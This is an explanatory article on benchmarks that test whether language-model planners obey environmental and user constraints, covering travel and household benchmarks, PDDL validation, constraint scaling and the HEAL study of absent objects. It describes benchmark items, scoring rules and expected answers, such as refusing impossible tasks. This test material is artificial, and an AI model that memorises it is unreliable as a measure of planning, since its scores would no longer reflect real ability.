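# Testing whether language-model planners respect environmental and user constraints

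## Environmental constraints, user constraints and how a plan is checked

A language-model planner is a language model that produces a sequence of steps meant to reach a goal, sometimes using software tools such as a flight search. People use these planners for travel itineraries, shift schedules, recipes and home repairs. A plan can read well and still fail because it requires something that is not available or includes something the user will not accept. Researchers measure both kinds of failure with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

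*AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of household tasks, gives two constraints that would each rule out the obvious plan for removing wrinkles from a suit, which is to iron it. "There is no iron at home" is an environmental constraint, a limit set by the world, such as a missing tool, a closed route or a physical law. (Some papers write "world constraint".) "I am concerned about using tools that generate high heat" is a user constraint, a limit set by the person the plan is for. A clothes steamer would still work for someone without an iron, but the user constraint rules out the steamer too, and probably a hair dryer, even if both are available.

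*PLANET*, a survey of planning benchmarks (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), lists constraints among the defining properties of planning, along with a starting state, a goal and actions that change one state into another. A plan is feasible if someone could carry it out in the environment as described, whether or not the user would want it.

### Why tests separate the two

Environmental and user constraints call for different remedies. If there is no iron, the planner has to find another tool or report that the job is impossible. A user who worries about heat may really be worried about scorch marks, and might accept a cool iron with a cloth over the jacket. Liu and colleagues likewise reason that limits of the world are objective and easy to verify, while people often relax their preferences. Developers also have to fix the two kinds of failure differently. A planner that books nonexistent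 flights needs better access to the timetable, whereas one that puts a nervous flyer on a plane needs to ask more questions or keep better track of the answers.

An overall score doesn't show whether a planner needs to improve on environmental constraints or user constraints. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a travel benchmark, tested 15 models, and the strongest, GPT-5.6, produced a fully correct plan for 46.2% of the solvable trips. The category scores show that it had more trouble with user constraints. It named only real entries in the benchmark's database on 94.9% of tasks and produced physically possible schedules on 86.3%, but it met all of the traveller's needs on only 50.7%. Amazon's Nova-Pro, which ranked last, did poorly on both kinds of constraint, with physically possible schedules on 6.8% of tasks and all of the traveller's needs met on 5.1%.

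### Requirements and preferences

A user constraint is either a requirement, which must hold, or a preference, which may give way to something else the person wants. Breaking a requirement makes a plan invalid, whereas missing a preference only makes it worse. *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning system in which people label their own constraints as hard or soft. It gives the example of cooking for someone with a gluten sensitivity, where avoiding gluten is a strict rule and the choice between spaghetti and penne is a matter of taste. Some earlier systems gave each constraint a numeric weight, but Lee and colleagues report that users had trouble telling how strictly a given weight would be enforced.

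The wording of a constraint is a poor guide to whether a benchmark treats it as a requirement, so one has to check the scoring rule. In AdaPlanBench, "I am concerned about" sounds like a preference, yet any plan that breaks such a constraint fails. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences are often softer and vaguer than their format allows. *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that many later papers reuse, calls five kinds of stated need "hard constraints": budget, room rules, room type, cuisine and means of transport. A wish for Italian food is therefore as binding as the traveller's budget.

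### Cases that resist sorting

Xie and colleagues classify a budget as a user constraint, but whether a traveller can keep to it also depends on prices, which are part of the environment. *ATLAS* (2025), a travel-planning system evaluated on TravelPlanner, puts both kinds of limit in one category by defining hard constraints as rules that come from the user's request or from search results. In Qi and colleagues' solvable tasks, the plan must stay within the budget. In 89 others, the budget is too low for even the cheapest possible trip, and the only correct answer is to refuse and name the budget as the reason.

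A wheelchair user's need for a lift is harder to classify, and working systems treat it differently. *OpenPaths* (Xiong, Zong and colleagues, 2026), a trip planner for New York, treats access as binding and removes unsuitable stations before it ranks routes. Only 472 of the 1,931 subway entrances in its data (24.4%) qualify. *ChatPlanner* (Yang, Xue and Chen, 2026), a transit planner for London, expresses access as a preference score, set at 0.95 out of 1 for a traveller with impaired mobility, compared with 0.8 for avoiding crowds. Its search treats access as one aim alongside others such as travel time and the number of changes, and discards a route only if another is at least as good on every count, so a fast route with stairs can stay on the list. Someone with a pushchair might want that option, but the *OpenPaths* approach is the right one for someone who cannot climb stairs, because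 they could not use the route.

Accessibility needs are hard to classify as user or environmental constraints, partly because they depend on both the person and the place. *Free-Will vs Free-Wheel* (2025), a study based on interviews with 51 wheelchair users and people who support them, treats accessibility as a relation between user, wheelchair and environment. A ramp that stops one person may be no trouble to another with a different chair. The need for step-free access is probably best classed as a user requirement, and the presence of a working lift as an environmental fact. A plan fails when the two do not match, and a benchmark that records only "constraint broken" cannot show whether the planner ignored the user's need or got the station's facilities wrong.

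Commonsense constraints are unstated rules that any sensible plan obeys. Xie and colleagues check eight of them:

- every item in the plan exists in the database;
- no key information is missing;
- each day's activities are in that day's city;
- the order of cities is reasonable;
- no restaurant appears twice;
- no attraction appears twice;
- the means of transport do not conflict, as driving one's own car and flying would;
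- each stay meets the accommodation's minimum number of nights.

*Analyzing Information Sharing and Coordination in Multi-Agent Planning* (2025), which uses the same benchmark, describes all eight rules as imposed by general real-world factors. That description fits the minimum stay, which a host sets and can enforce, but it fits the restaurant rule poorly, since nothing stops a traveller from going back to a place they liked. The eight rules are a mixture of environmental limits and guesses about taste. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that people define common sense differently and that the list rests on the team's own consensus.

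### Four ways to check a plan

The strictest check is a validator, a program that executes a plan against formal rules and reports whether it is legal and reaches the goal. Blocksworld, for example, is an old puzzle about stacking blocks on a table. According to Li and colleagues, its rules allow only one block to move at a time, and only if nothing sits on top of it. Suppose block A sits on block B and the goal is B on A. The validator starts from that arrangement, tests whether the first step is allowed, updates the arrangement and goes on to the next step. "Pick up B" fails at once because A is on top of it. "Lift A off B, put A on the table, pick up B, stack B on A" passes. The validator gives an exact verdict on any plan, including one the puzzle's designer never thought of.

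A validator checks only the rules that someone has written for it. In U-Define, Lee and colleagues use a similar tool called a model checker. It takes a formal description of the possible states and the moves between them, plus a list of logical properties, such as that unlocking a door comes before entering. It then checks whether the properties hold in every behaviour the description allows. A language model translates the user's plain-English constraints into this formal language. If the translation is wrong, the model checker checks a property the user didn't ask for.

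Many travel benchmarks check plans with a rule script and a database. The script takes a structured plan and applies a small test for each constraint, such as looking up the flight number, comparing the total price with the budget, or counting the nights in each hotel. It can check any constraint that depends only on database fields, and it gives the same result every time, but it cannot assess whether a day is pleasant. Qi and colleagues extend the method to travellers' needs by linking each type of traveller, including "disabled traveler", to a list of facilities and testing whether the bookings offer them. The test is exact, but the list is based on the designers' view of what such a traveller needs. A pass also shows only that the plan is consistent with the database, which in TREK is synthetic. Because a script needs input in a fixed form, Xie and colleagues first had a language model,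 GPT-4-Turbo, extract the bookings from the planner's prose, so their check is not purely mechanical.

No database lists everything people own or what happens when they misuse each object. Checking a plan for the suit means deciding whether it involves high heat and whether it would remove the wrinkles. An LLM judge, a language model that decides whether a plan breaks a constraint or how good it is, can do this for any plan in any wording. Qi and colleagues object that a judge's score cannot certify that a plan is executable, and they cite research in which judges favoured longer answers and their own output. This objection is strong where a database could settle the question, as with flight times, but weaker for household tasks, where the alternative is a human reader. Some designs combine methods. Lee and colleagues use the model checker for hard constraints and a judge for soft ones, and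 *Behavior2Trip* (2026), a benchmark for personalised travel planning, reports a judge's pass rate alongside the pass rates for individual constraints.

The remaining method is to compare the plan with a reference answer. Natural Plan, a 2024 benchmark of trip, meeting and calendar problems, scores by exact match. This is easy to run and unambiguous, and it works when a problem has one right answer, such as the only hour at which three people are all free. However, it marks a good plan wrong if it differs from the reference. If the stored answer for the suit is to hang it in a steamy bathroom, a planner that suggests a damp towel and a weight gets no credit, even if the towel works. Liu and colleagues argue that such scoring understates what planners can do and rewards surface imitation.

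Reference answers can also be used, more safely, to show that a task is solvable. Xie and colleagues paid 20 graduate students to write one plan for each of their 1,225 requests and accepted a plan only if it passed every scripted check. The tested planner's plan must pass the same checks, but it doesn't have to resemble the student's.

### Counting constraints and counting plans

Once each constraint has been checked, the results can be summarized in three pass rates. The micro pass rate is the number of constraints passed across all plans, divided by the number that applied. The macro pass rate is the share of plans that meet every applicable constraint in a family, such as all the commonsense rules. The final pass rate extends the macro rate to all families at once. *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026) counts a plan as passing only if the planner delivered it and it met all the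 commonsense and hard constraints.

The two rates can differ widely. If ten plans are each checked against 13 constraints and ten of the 130 checks fail, the micro pass rate is 92.3% however the failures are distributed. The macro pass rate is zero if each plan has one failure, but 90% if one plan has all ten.

A planner that meets each constraint reliably can still produce many plans that break at least one. TravelPlanner has 13 constraints, eight commonsense and five hard. If a planner meets each one 95% of the time, and failures are independent, the chance that a plan meets all 13 is 0.95 to the 13th power, or about 51%. If a request specifies only a budget, nine constraints apply and the chance rises to 63%. For 90% of plans to meet all 13, the planner would have to meet each constraint about 99.2% of the time.

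Real failures are not quite independent. Xie and colleagues published the pass rate on every constraint for GPT-4-Turbo, a 2023 model that newer ones have long overtaken. Given all the necessary information in advance, it met 80.6% of the commonsense constraints, but only 15.2% of its plans met all eight. Multiplying its eight pass rates together gives between 8% and 14%, depending on the difficulty of the request. The measured figure is a little higher, which suggests that failures tend to occur together in the same plans. Assuming independence still gives a fair first estimate and explains most of the drop.

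Published pass rates also use different denominators. Xie and colleagues define the final pass rate as a share of all tested plans, while *ATLAS* describes it as a share of delivered plans. If a planner delivers plans for 90 of 100 requests and 45 of those plans pass, the rate is 45% by the first description and 50% by the second.

An all-or-nothing count is right for requirements, since a plan that meets 95% of them is still unusable if its hotel does not exist, but it is too harsh for preferences because it treats them as requirements too. *Trip+* (2026), another travel benchmark, scores each soft preference 1, 0.5 or 0 and groups the rules into separate families, such as pace, exposure to weather and value for money, with no overall preference score. A plan can then lose half a point for a rushed afternoon and still count as usable.

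## Classical planning problems with added constraints

Researchers in automated planning had exact ways to write down and check plans long before language models existed. Their test problems are small and artificial, but they let evaluators isolate the effect of a constraint by adding it to a problem that a language model can already solve and measuring the change in score.

### PDDL and how a validator rejects a plan

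Planning researchers write most of these problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A domain file lists the facts that can be true of objects, called predicates, and the available actions. A problem file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, introduce the language with the Blocksworld action for picking up a block, which looks roughly like this:

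```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?b)
  :precondition (and (arm-empty) (on-table ?b) (clear ?b))
  :effect (and (holding ?b)
               (not (arm-empty)) (not (on-table ?b)) (not (clear ?b))))
```

The symbol `?b` stands for any block, and a block is clear if nothing sits on top of it. The preconditions are the facts that must be true before the action, and the effects are the facts that the action makes true or false. Blocksworld has three other actions: putting a held block on the table, stacking it on another block, and unstacking a block from the one beneath it.

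VAL, the validator behind most of the studies below, takes a domain file, a problem file and a plan. Suppose a red block sits on a blue one, a yellow block stands beside them, and the goal is blue on red. A planner proposes "unstack red from blue, pick up blue, stack blue on red". VAL proceeds as follows:

1. It loads the starting state: red is on blue, blue and yellow are on the table, red and yellow are clear, and the arm is empty.
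2. It tests "unstack red from blue". Red is on blue, red is clear and the arm is empty, so the action is legal. VAL updates the state: the arm now holds red, and blue is clear.
3. It tests "pick up blue". Blue is on the table and clear, but the arm is not empty. VAL stops and rejects the plan.

The planner omitted the step that puts the red block down. VAL accepts the plan once that step is added. A plan can also fail when every step is legal. For example, "Unstack red from blue, put red down" breaks no rule but stops before reaching the goal.

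### Constraints on the whole course of a plan

An ordinary PDDL goal describes only the final state, so it cannot require the yellow block to stay put throughout. Gerevini and Long (2005), in *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3*, extended the language for the fifth International Planning Competition, a contest between planning programs. In PDDL3 the requirement takes one line:

```
(:constraints (always (on-table yellow)))
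```

To check it, a program looks at every state the plan passes through. The corrected four-step plan passes because yellow never leaves the table. A plan that lifts yellow and puts it back fails, although it ends in the same place. Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *LEXICON*, define five such constraints over the sequence of states:

- *always* A: A is true in every state;
- *sometime* A: A is true in at least one state;
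- *at most once* A: A is true during no more than one unbroken run of states;
- *sometime before* A, B: if A is ever true, B was true in an earlier state;
- *sometime after* A, B: if A is ever true, B is true in that state or a later one.

PDDL3 can also turn any of these into a preference. The author gives the constraint a name and a penalty:

```
(:constraints (preference yellow-stays (always (on-table yellow))))
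(:metric minimize (* 5 (is-violated yellow-stays)))
```

A plan that moves the yellow block is now valid but incurs a penalty of 5. When several preferences can't all be satisfied, their weights determine which to violate. In an example from the reference site planning.wiki, a lorry's plan incurs a penalty of 10 if it fails to visit London before Glasgow and 5 if it fails to finish at the depot. If no route can do both, the better plan visits London before Glasgow and finishes away from the depot.

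The two constraint benchmarks described below use only hard constraints, so they test whether a language model can obey a rule but not whether it can choose sensibly between two preferences.

### From 3% to level with classical planners

Early language models rarely solved Blocksworld problems, even without added constraints. Valmeekam and colleagues described the rules in English, showed one solved example and asked for a plan for a new arrangement of at most five blocks. GPT-3 produced a valid plan for 6 of 600 problems, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions for 41 of 600, and the open model BLOOM for 4 of 250, an average of about 3%. Of 50 people who tried one problem each, 39 succeeded. A classical planner took 0.15 seconds on average to find a shortest plan.

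PlanBench, by the same five researchers, became a common test of planning by language models. It covers further domains such as logistics, and includes "Mystery Blocksworld", which disguises the names in the original puzzle so that a model cannot rely on what it has read about stacking blocks.

PlanBench is now close to solved. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested models on four of PlanBench's problem sets, including Mystery Blocksworld. Gemini-3-Flash averaged 97% without help. GPT-5.4 did much worse alone, but with the paper's PDDL-based system it reached 100% on three of the sets and over 90% on the fourth.

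PlanBench's Blocksworld problems stop at five blocks, so Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 harder tasks in eight competition domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks, for *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, and the validator VAL checked every plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, solved 245 tasks. The best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per task. GPT-5 solved 205, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none. As recently as September 2025, Goebel and Zips's *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* reported a best score of 63.4% on a different set of competition problems, using models such as o1.

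When Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name with a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks, while GPT-5 fell to 152. Gemini's written reasoning often identified four of the domains from their structure alone, so memory may have helped there. On the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total, which is good evidence that it was not just recalling old solutions.

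Classical planners keep some advantages over language models. Scorpion Maidu solved 31 of 45 planetary-rover tasks and all 45 lift-control tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 and 36, respectively. Scorpion Maidu also runs on a single processor core, whereas the language models need clusters of graphics chips and far more energy. A language model's plan is not guaranteed to be valid until a validator has checked it.

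### What one added sentence does

Gemini-3-Flash solves nearly all of PlanBench, but its Blocksworld score falls by two-fifths when a one-sentence constraint is added to each problem. In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 such constraints for Blocksworld and 100 for CoinCollector, a game about finding a coin in a house, and paired each with a suitable problem. They built two more datasets from the Blocksworld problems, one with 50 blocks in every problem and one with disguised names. For each pair, they rewrote the PDDL files by hand to include the constraint, so that VAL could check plans against both the constraint and the ordinary rules.

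They sort constraints by the part of the formal problem that each one changes. Applied to the red, blue and yellow blocks, their examples work like this:

- An *initial* constraint changes the starting state: all three blocks are on the table. The plan shrinks to picking up blue and stacking it on red.
- A *goal* constraint changes the desired result: all three blocks should end up on the table. The plan is to unstack red and put it down.
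- An *action* constraint limits what the planner may do: whenever it moves red, it must move yellow straight afterwards. The plan gains two steps, picking yellow up and putting it down.
- A *state* constraint limits the situations the plan may pass through: once the plan starts, no stack may be more than one block high. No plan exists, because the goal is itself a stack of two.

These categories do not correspond exactly to the distinction between environmental and user constraints. An initial constraint is usually a fact about the world and a goal constraint is usually something the user wants, but a rule about actions or states could come from either source. For example, a room may be off limits because the door is jammed or because someone is asleep in it.

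Huang and colleagues tested each language model in two roles. As a planner, the model read the description and wrote the steps. As a translator (which they call a "formalizer"), it wrote the problem in a formal language, and a solver, a conventional search program, found the plan. The translator either wrote everything at once or described the problem without the constraint and then edited that description. In some runs, it also had up to three chances to repair code that produced an error message. The main result covers four reasoning models, and the full tables add versions and models without extended reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct plans on the 100 ordinary Blocksworld problems, without and then with the constraint.

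| Model | Planner | Translator, PDDL in one go | Translator, PDDL edited and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 98 → 59 | 97 → 60 | 97 → 76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91 → 54 | 69 → 40 | 75 → 56 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 92 → 48 | 65 → 39 | 66 → 44 |
| Qwen3-32B | 61 → 28 | 16 → 16 | 27 → 24 |

The researchers report that adding constraints often halves planners' scores. Among the planners here, the loss ranges from two-fifths of the original score for Gemini-3-Flash to just over half for Qwen3-32B.

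Translation does not reliably solve the problem. On constrained Blocksworld, Gemini-3-Flash scores 17 points higher when it translates, with editing and repair, than when it plans. DeepSeek-R1 gains only two points, and DeepSeek-V3.2 does better as a planner. In CoinCollector, Gemini-3-Flash scores 57% with either method. Translation helps more when the names are disguised. With constraints, Gemini-3-Flash then scores 25% as a planner and 55% as a translator that edits its first draft. With 50 blocks, the two methods are nearly equal, at 42% and 43%.

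A solver enforces only the constraints encoded in its input. To encode "Do not stack block1 on top of block2", Huang and colleagues had to add a new predicate, make its absence a precondition of stacking, and record in the starting state that it applies to these two blocks. If the translator misses any of these changes, the solver correctly solves the wrong problem. Once the models could repair their syntax errors, most of the remaining mistakes were of this kind.

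The choice of formal language also mattered. PDDL3 can express constraints directly, but using it did not improve results overall, and models made more syntax errors in it. The researchers suspect that the models saw little PDDL3 in training. When Gemini-3-Flash wrote code for an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying logical and arithmetic conditions, it never scored above 31% on constrained Blocksworld. Linear temporal logic, which describes what must hold next, always or eventually, suited only the simpler CoinCollector, where Gemini-3-Flash fell from 97% to 36%.

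Some of the drop may follow from the design. The example of an initial constraint contradicts the problem description, which has just placed red on blue, so a planner that follows the original description will fail. A person might well ask which statement to believe. But the researchers found no decisive difference between the categories, so contradictions probably don't explain most of the loss.

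Huang and colleagues define correctness as the share of plans that pass validation, but they do not explain how they score problems that have no valid plan. If every such problem counts as a failure, part of the drop in scores is unavoidable. A few scores rose when constraints were added. Qwen3-32B, for example, went from 2% to 13% when writing SMT code with repairs. Either some constraints made the problems easier, as in the goal example, or a failure to produce any plan sometimes counted as the right answer.

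### Adding constraints until the planner fails

Mantenoglou and colleagues wanted constraints that a program could produce in any quantity. Their benchmark, LexiCon, covers Blocksworld, logistics, household tasks and two grid worlds. It builds each problem around a solution that no longer works:

1. The generator draws a random problem and uses a classical planner to find a shortest plan.
2. It samples a possible constraint. It discards the candidate if the existing plan already satisfies it, if it conflicts with the problem or an earlier constraint, or if it would be redundant.
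3. It repeats this until it has the requested number of constraints.
4. A compiler rewrites the constrained problem as an ordinary one, and the classical planner solves it again. The length of this plan is the new minimum.
5. Templates turn the problem into English.

In one of the grid worlds, for example, an agent can reach a red ball in four actions by going through a green door. The generator requires the green door to stay locked and a purple box to be in another room at some point. With these constraints, the shortest plan takes 14 actions.

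A verifier judges each answer by simulating it on the rewritten problem. A plan is *invalid* if it includes an impossible action, breaks a constraint or fails to reach the goal. A valid plan is *optimal* if it uses the fewest possible actions and *suboptimal* if it uses more. On the red-ball problem, OpenAI's o3 tried to pick up the purple box without facing it, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to put the box down in front of a door. Both plans were invalid because they broke the rules of the environment. DeepSeek R1 left the box out of its plan altogether, which was also invalid because it broke an added constraint.

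Models without extended reasoning solved few problems. With one constraint, GPT-4.1 found an optimal plan for 3% of Blocksworld problems and a valid one for 16%. DeepSeek V3 did best on household tasks, with optimal plans for 15% and valid plans for 21%. No model in this group found an optimal plan for any problem with more than one constraint.

The five reasoning models (o3, GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking) often managed a few constraints and then declined sharply. In Blocksworld, o3's share of optimal plans was:

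| Number of constraints | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal plans | 76% | 30% | 26% | 10% | 0% |

With ten constraints, most of the models failed to find even a suboptimal plan for most problems.

This is roughly the pattern that accumulating errors would produce. If each constraint independently left a 76% chance of success, three would leave 44%, five 25%, seven 15% and ten 6%. The match is reasonable given that each figure in the table comes from only 30 problems, so a single problem changes it by about three percentage points. Accumulating errors could therefore explain the results without a fixed limit on how many constraints o3 can handle.

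Problems with more constraints also tend to need longer plans, because the generator picks constraints that disrupt the shortest one. Longer plans give the planner more chances to lose track of where things are. A better experiment would vary the number of constraints but keep the minimum plan length the same. The optimal score also depends on finding the shortest plan, so a plan that obeys every constraint but takes one extra step misses the top verdict. The share of valid plans is therefore a better measure of whether planners respect constraints.

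The checking also has a weakness. If a model writes an action in the wrong format, the verifier substitutes the legal action with the most similar spelling. This hardly affects o3 or GPT-5, but 96% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's plans for Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, needed such a correction at ten constraints, so its results there depend partly on guesses about the intended actions.

All nine models date from 2025 or earlier. Gemini 3.1 Pro far outscored GPT-5 on the unconstrained tasks, so newer models would probably handle more constraints before their scores fell. Mantenoglou and colleagues expected this and designed the generator so that researchers can keep adding constraints. Scores at any one constraint level are therefore weak evidence about planning in general, and the rate of decline is more informative.

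### Impossible tasks and plans made while acting

Every LexiCon problem has a solution, so the benchmark cannot show whether a planner notices when constraints rule out every plan. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with 50 tasks, ten of them impossible. The systems received each task in English, while the PDDL version was kept hidden for checking. In one impossible logistics task, the destination city has lost its only truck. Systems could answer that a task was unsolvable, but they did so in only 32 of 360 attempts at impossible tasks (8.9%). They wrongly gave that answer once in 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks.

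The study also compared writing a whole plan in advance with choosing actions one at a time. GPT-4o solved 77.5% of the solvable tasks when it was told to reason step by step and write the whole plan in advance. The best result for choosing actions one at a time, also with GPT-4o, was 40%. The systems that acted this way could request the current state at any time, but did so before only 7.3% of their actions. Two-thirds of their attempts at solvable tasks ended with an action whose preconditions were not met. The researchers stopped the run after any such action because it could be dangerous in a real system. They acknowledge that reporting the error instead would have favoured these systems, so the size of the gap depends partly on that rule.

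Although the study is recent, it doesn't update the scores for current models. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose four models without extended reasoning, from the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 families, because the prompting methods they were testing were designed for such models. It is still worth testing whether newer models recognise impossible tasks more often, since a model that can solve problems may still fail to recognise when one has no solution.

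### The cost of exact checking

Constraints for VAL must be written in the predicates and actions of the domain file, which is easy for a rule like "never unlock the green door" but soon becomes harder for others. Huang and colleagues point out that PDDL3's constraint syntax cannot by itself express a rule about actions, such as moving yellow immediately after red. It can limit the height of a stack only if someone first adds a predicate for height. LexiCon excludes constraints on actions and on continuous quantities.

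Everyday constraints are even harder to encode in PDDL. If a user worries about high heat near a suit, whoever writes the domain file would need to define a predicate for high heat and decide whether it applies to each tool in the house, including a hair dryer on its low setting. Exact checking in such cases still depends on that person's judgement.

The need for precision also affects how the constraints are worded in English. LexiCon introduces its constraints with phrases such as "The following expression must hold in every state", which are hard to misread but don't sound like something a user would say. Huang's team wrote more natural sentences, averaging about 16 words, and left combined and ambiguous constraints for later work. A model that does well on either benchmark has shown that it can follow a clearly stated rule, but it may still misunderstand a preference that a person mentions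 in passing, such as wanting to keep the noise down.

PDDL also encodes environmental and user constraints in the same way. One of the competition domains used by Corrêa and colleagues involves making sandwiches for children with allergies, and it has to encode the allergies in the same terms as the rules of the kitchen. Likewise, once "do not stack block1 on block2" has become a precondition, VAL checks it just like the rule that the arm must be empty. But VAL reports which precondition failed, so benchmark designers could mark the preconditions that came from a user and count those failures separately.

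## HEAL and CostBench: missing objects and failing tools

A validator rejects any step that uses a missing object, but the planner still has to decide what to do instead. HEAL tests how language models respond when a household instruction mentions objects that aren't in the house. CostBench tests how they respond when software tools fail or change price partway through a travel task.

### Instructions that do not match the scene

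Language-model planners have long produced plans that use objects that aren't there. In *Embodied Task Planning with Large Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) described how GPT-3.5 would plan to pour wine into a glass when asked for some, even in a house that had only mugs. To fix this, they gave the planner a list of the objects in the house.

*HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) supplied such a list and then made the instruction disagree with it. It builds on *Embodied Agent Interface* (2024), a benchmark in which a model turns an everyday instruction into goals that a robot's software can use. The model receives the instruction and the object list, which includes each object's current and possible states. It must return goals for the states of objects, such as "washing machine: on", and for relations between two objects, such as "soap inside washing machine". Other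 software would plan the robot's movements from these goals, so HEAL tests the step just before planning. Errors at this step still matter, because if the model's goals include a washing machine that isn't there, the robot would go looking for it.

The researchers produced 2,574 mismatched prompts from tasks in two household simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. They used four kinds of mismatch:

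- *Distractor*: GPT-4o adds up to three absent objects to the instruction without changing the task, as in "Find the basket of clothes past the microwave".
- *Removal*: the list omits something the task needs, such as the washing machine on laundry day.
- *Synonym*: the list calls the washing machine a "washer" and the soap "detergent".
- *Contradiction*: the list comes from an unrelated scene, so everything the task needs is missing. The user wants soap put in the washing machine, but the room contains only a table and a plate.

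For distractors and synonyms, the right answer is the original set of goals. For removals and contradictions, Chakraborty and colleagues accept only a refusal or an empty set of goals.

HEAL measures invented objects in two ways. CHAIR divides the number of invented objects by the number of all objects in the output. If a model lists a basket, clothes, soap and an absent washing machine, its rate is 25%. This rate depends on how many other objects the model mentions, so HEAL also uses POPE, the share of objects known to be absent that the output mentions. The two measures can differ widely. In BEHAVIOR's contradictory scenes, GPT-4o mentioned only 10% of the absent objects, but invented objects made up 32% of all the objects in its output.

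The table gives the POPE rates for VirtualHome, as percentages of absent objects mentioned. For synonyms, it counts uses of the old name.

| Model | Distractor | Removal | Synonym | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0 | 8 | 7 | 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 46 | 37 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 5 | 39 | 20 | 47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21 | 47 | 22 | 60 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 31 | 27 | 61 |
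| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking on | 0 | 51 | 8 | 62 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 57 | 38 | 31 | 63 |
| Llama 3 8B | 61 | 37 | 27 | 66 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 81 | 47 | 28 | 67 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 19 | 36 | 26 | 67 |
| Mistral Large | 9 | 55 | 17 | 68 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 51 | 40 | 26 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 73 | 48 | 17 | 71 |

Contradictions produced the highest rate in ten of the thirteen rows. The larger models mostly ignored distractors, while several small ones included them in the goals.

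The distractor and synonym columns overstate the problem. One distractor prompt reads "Place books on the shelf. Be sure not to bump into the printer." A model that adds the goal of not touching the printer has invented an object by HEAL's definition, but the user asked for that goal, and it is harmless in a room without a printer. A model that writes "washing machine" when the list has "washer" may cause an error in the robot's software, but it hasn't invented a machine. The removal and contradiction columns are better evidence that models plan around things that don't exist.

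Rates were lower in BEHAVIOR, where no model mentioned more than 26% of the absent objects in contradictory scenes and Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentioned none. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute this to BEHAVIOR's instructions, which are mostly direct, such as placing a modem under a table. A VirtualHome instruction such as writing an email requires the model to infer that it needs a computer and a keyboard, and a model that infers unstated objects may also include some that aren't there.

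### Inventing, substituting and failing to decline

One VirtualHome instruction is "Pick up cat. Rub hand on cat." The scene list includes a washing machine and a pair of trousers, but no cat. A model replied that the goal could not be fulfilled because there was no cat, but then set a goal of grabbing the trousers anyway.

The trousers are on the list and "grabbed" is a valid state for them, so the goal contains nothing invented, but it doesn't help a user who wanted to stroke a cat. In similar cases, a model turned on the shower because there was no washing machine, and another answer to "Wax the dust off the vehicle" was to remove dust from a bed and a door.

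These examples involve three kinds of failure. A planner *invents* an object when it includes one that isn't in the scene. It makes a bad *substitution* when it uses a real object that can't serve the purpose. It *fails to decline* when it returns goals even though nothing in the scene can serve the purpose. Grabbing the trousers is a bad substitution and a failure to decline, but not an invention, so a test that counted only invented objects would miss it.

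Substitution is sometimes the right answer. Most people would prefer wine in a mug to a refusal, but HEAL's scoring makes no allowance for this. If the soap is missing, a model that washes the clothes without it gets no credit, although some users would be content with that.

Chakraborty and colleagues measured how often five of the larger models declined, counting only outputs that invented nothing. In VirtualHome's contradictory scenes, the rates were 74% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 66% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 19% for Llama 3.3 70B and 17% for Mistral Large. After removals, the rates ranged from 3% to 20%. The strict scoring may explain some of the low rates after removals, but it is a weak explanation for low rates in contradictory scenes, where everything the task needs is missing.

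The model in the cat example had identified the problem before it set the wrong goal. Two small DeepSeek models show the same pattern in their written reasoning. The task was to run a washing machine in a room with a table, a cupboard and a plate. One model wrote that the machine "isn't listed in the initial objects, but it's implied", and decided to include it.

The researchers told three small models exactly which of the objects in their answers were missing, and asked for a revision. Distractor rates then fell to about 5% or less. In contradictory scenes, however, the revised answers still mentioned between 25% and 42% of the absent objects. Because the models had been told these objects were missing, a failure to notice their absence can't explain the remaining errors.

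### Giving the planner permission to decline

HEAL's models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones have similar trouble. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on photographs of indoor scenes paired with instructions that a robot should not carry out as given. When the instruction named a missing object, such as a rubber duck, the models declined or asked for clarification 41% of the time on average. GPT-5.4 invented a target in 430 of its failures, and in 287 it planned to search for the object and then act on it. Some of these searches may have been sensible, since a photograph shows only part of a house.

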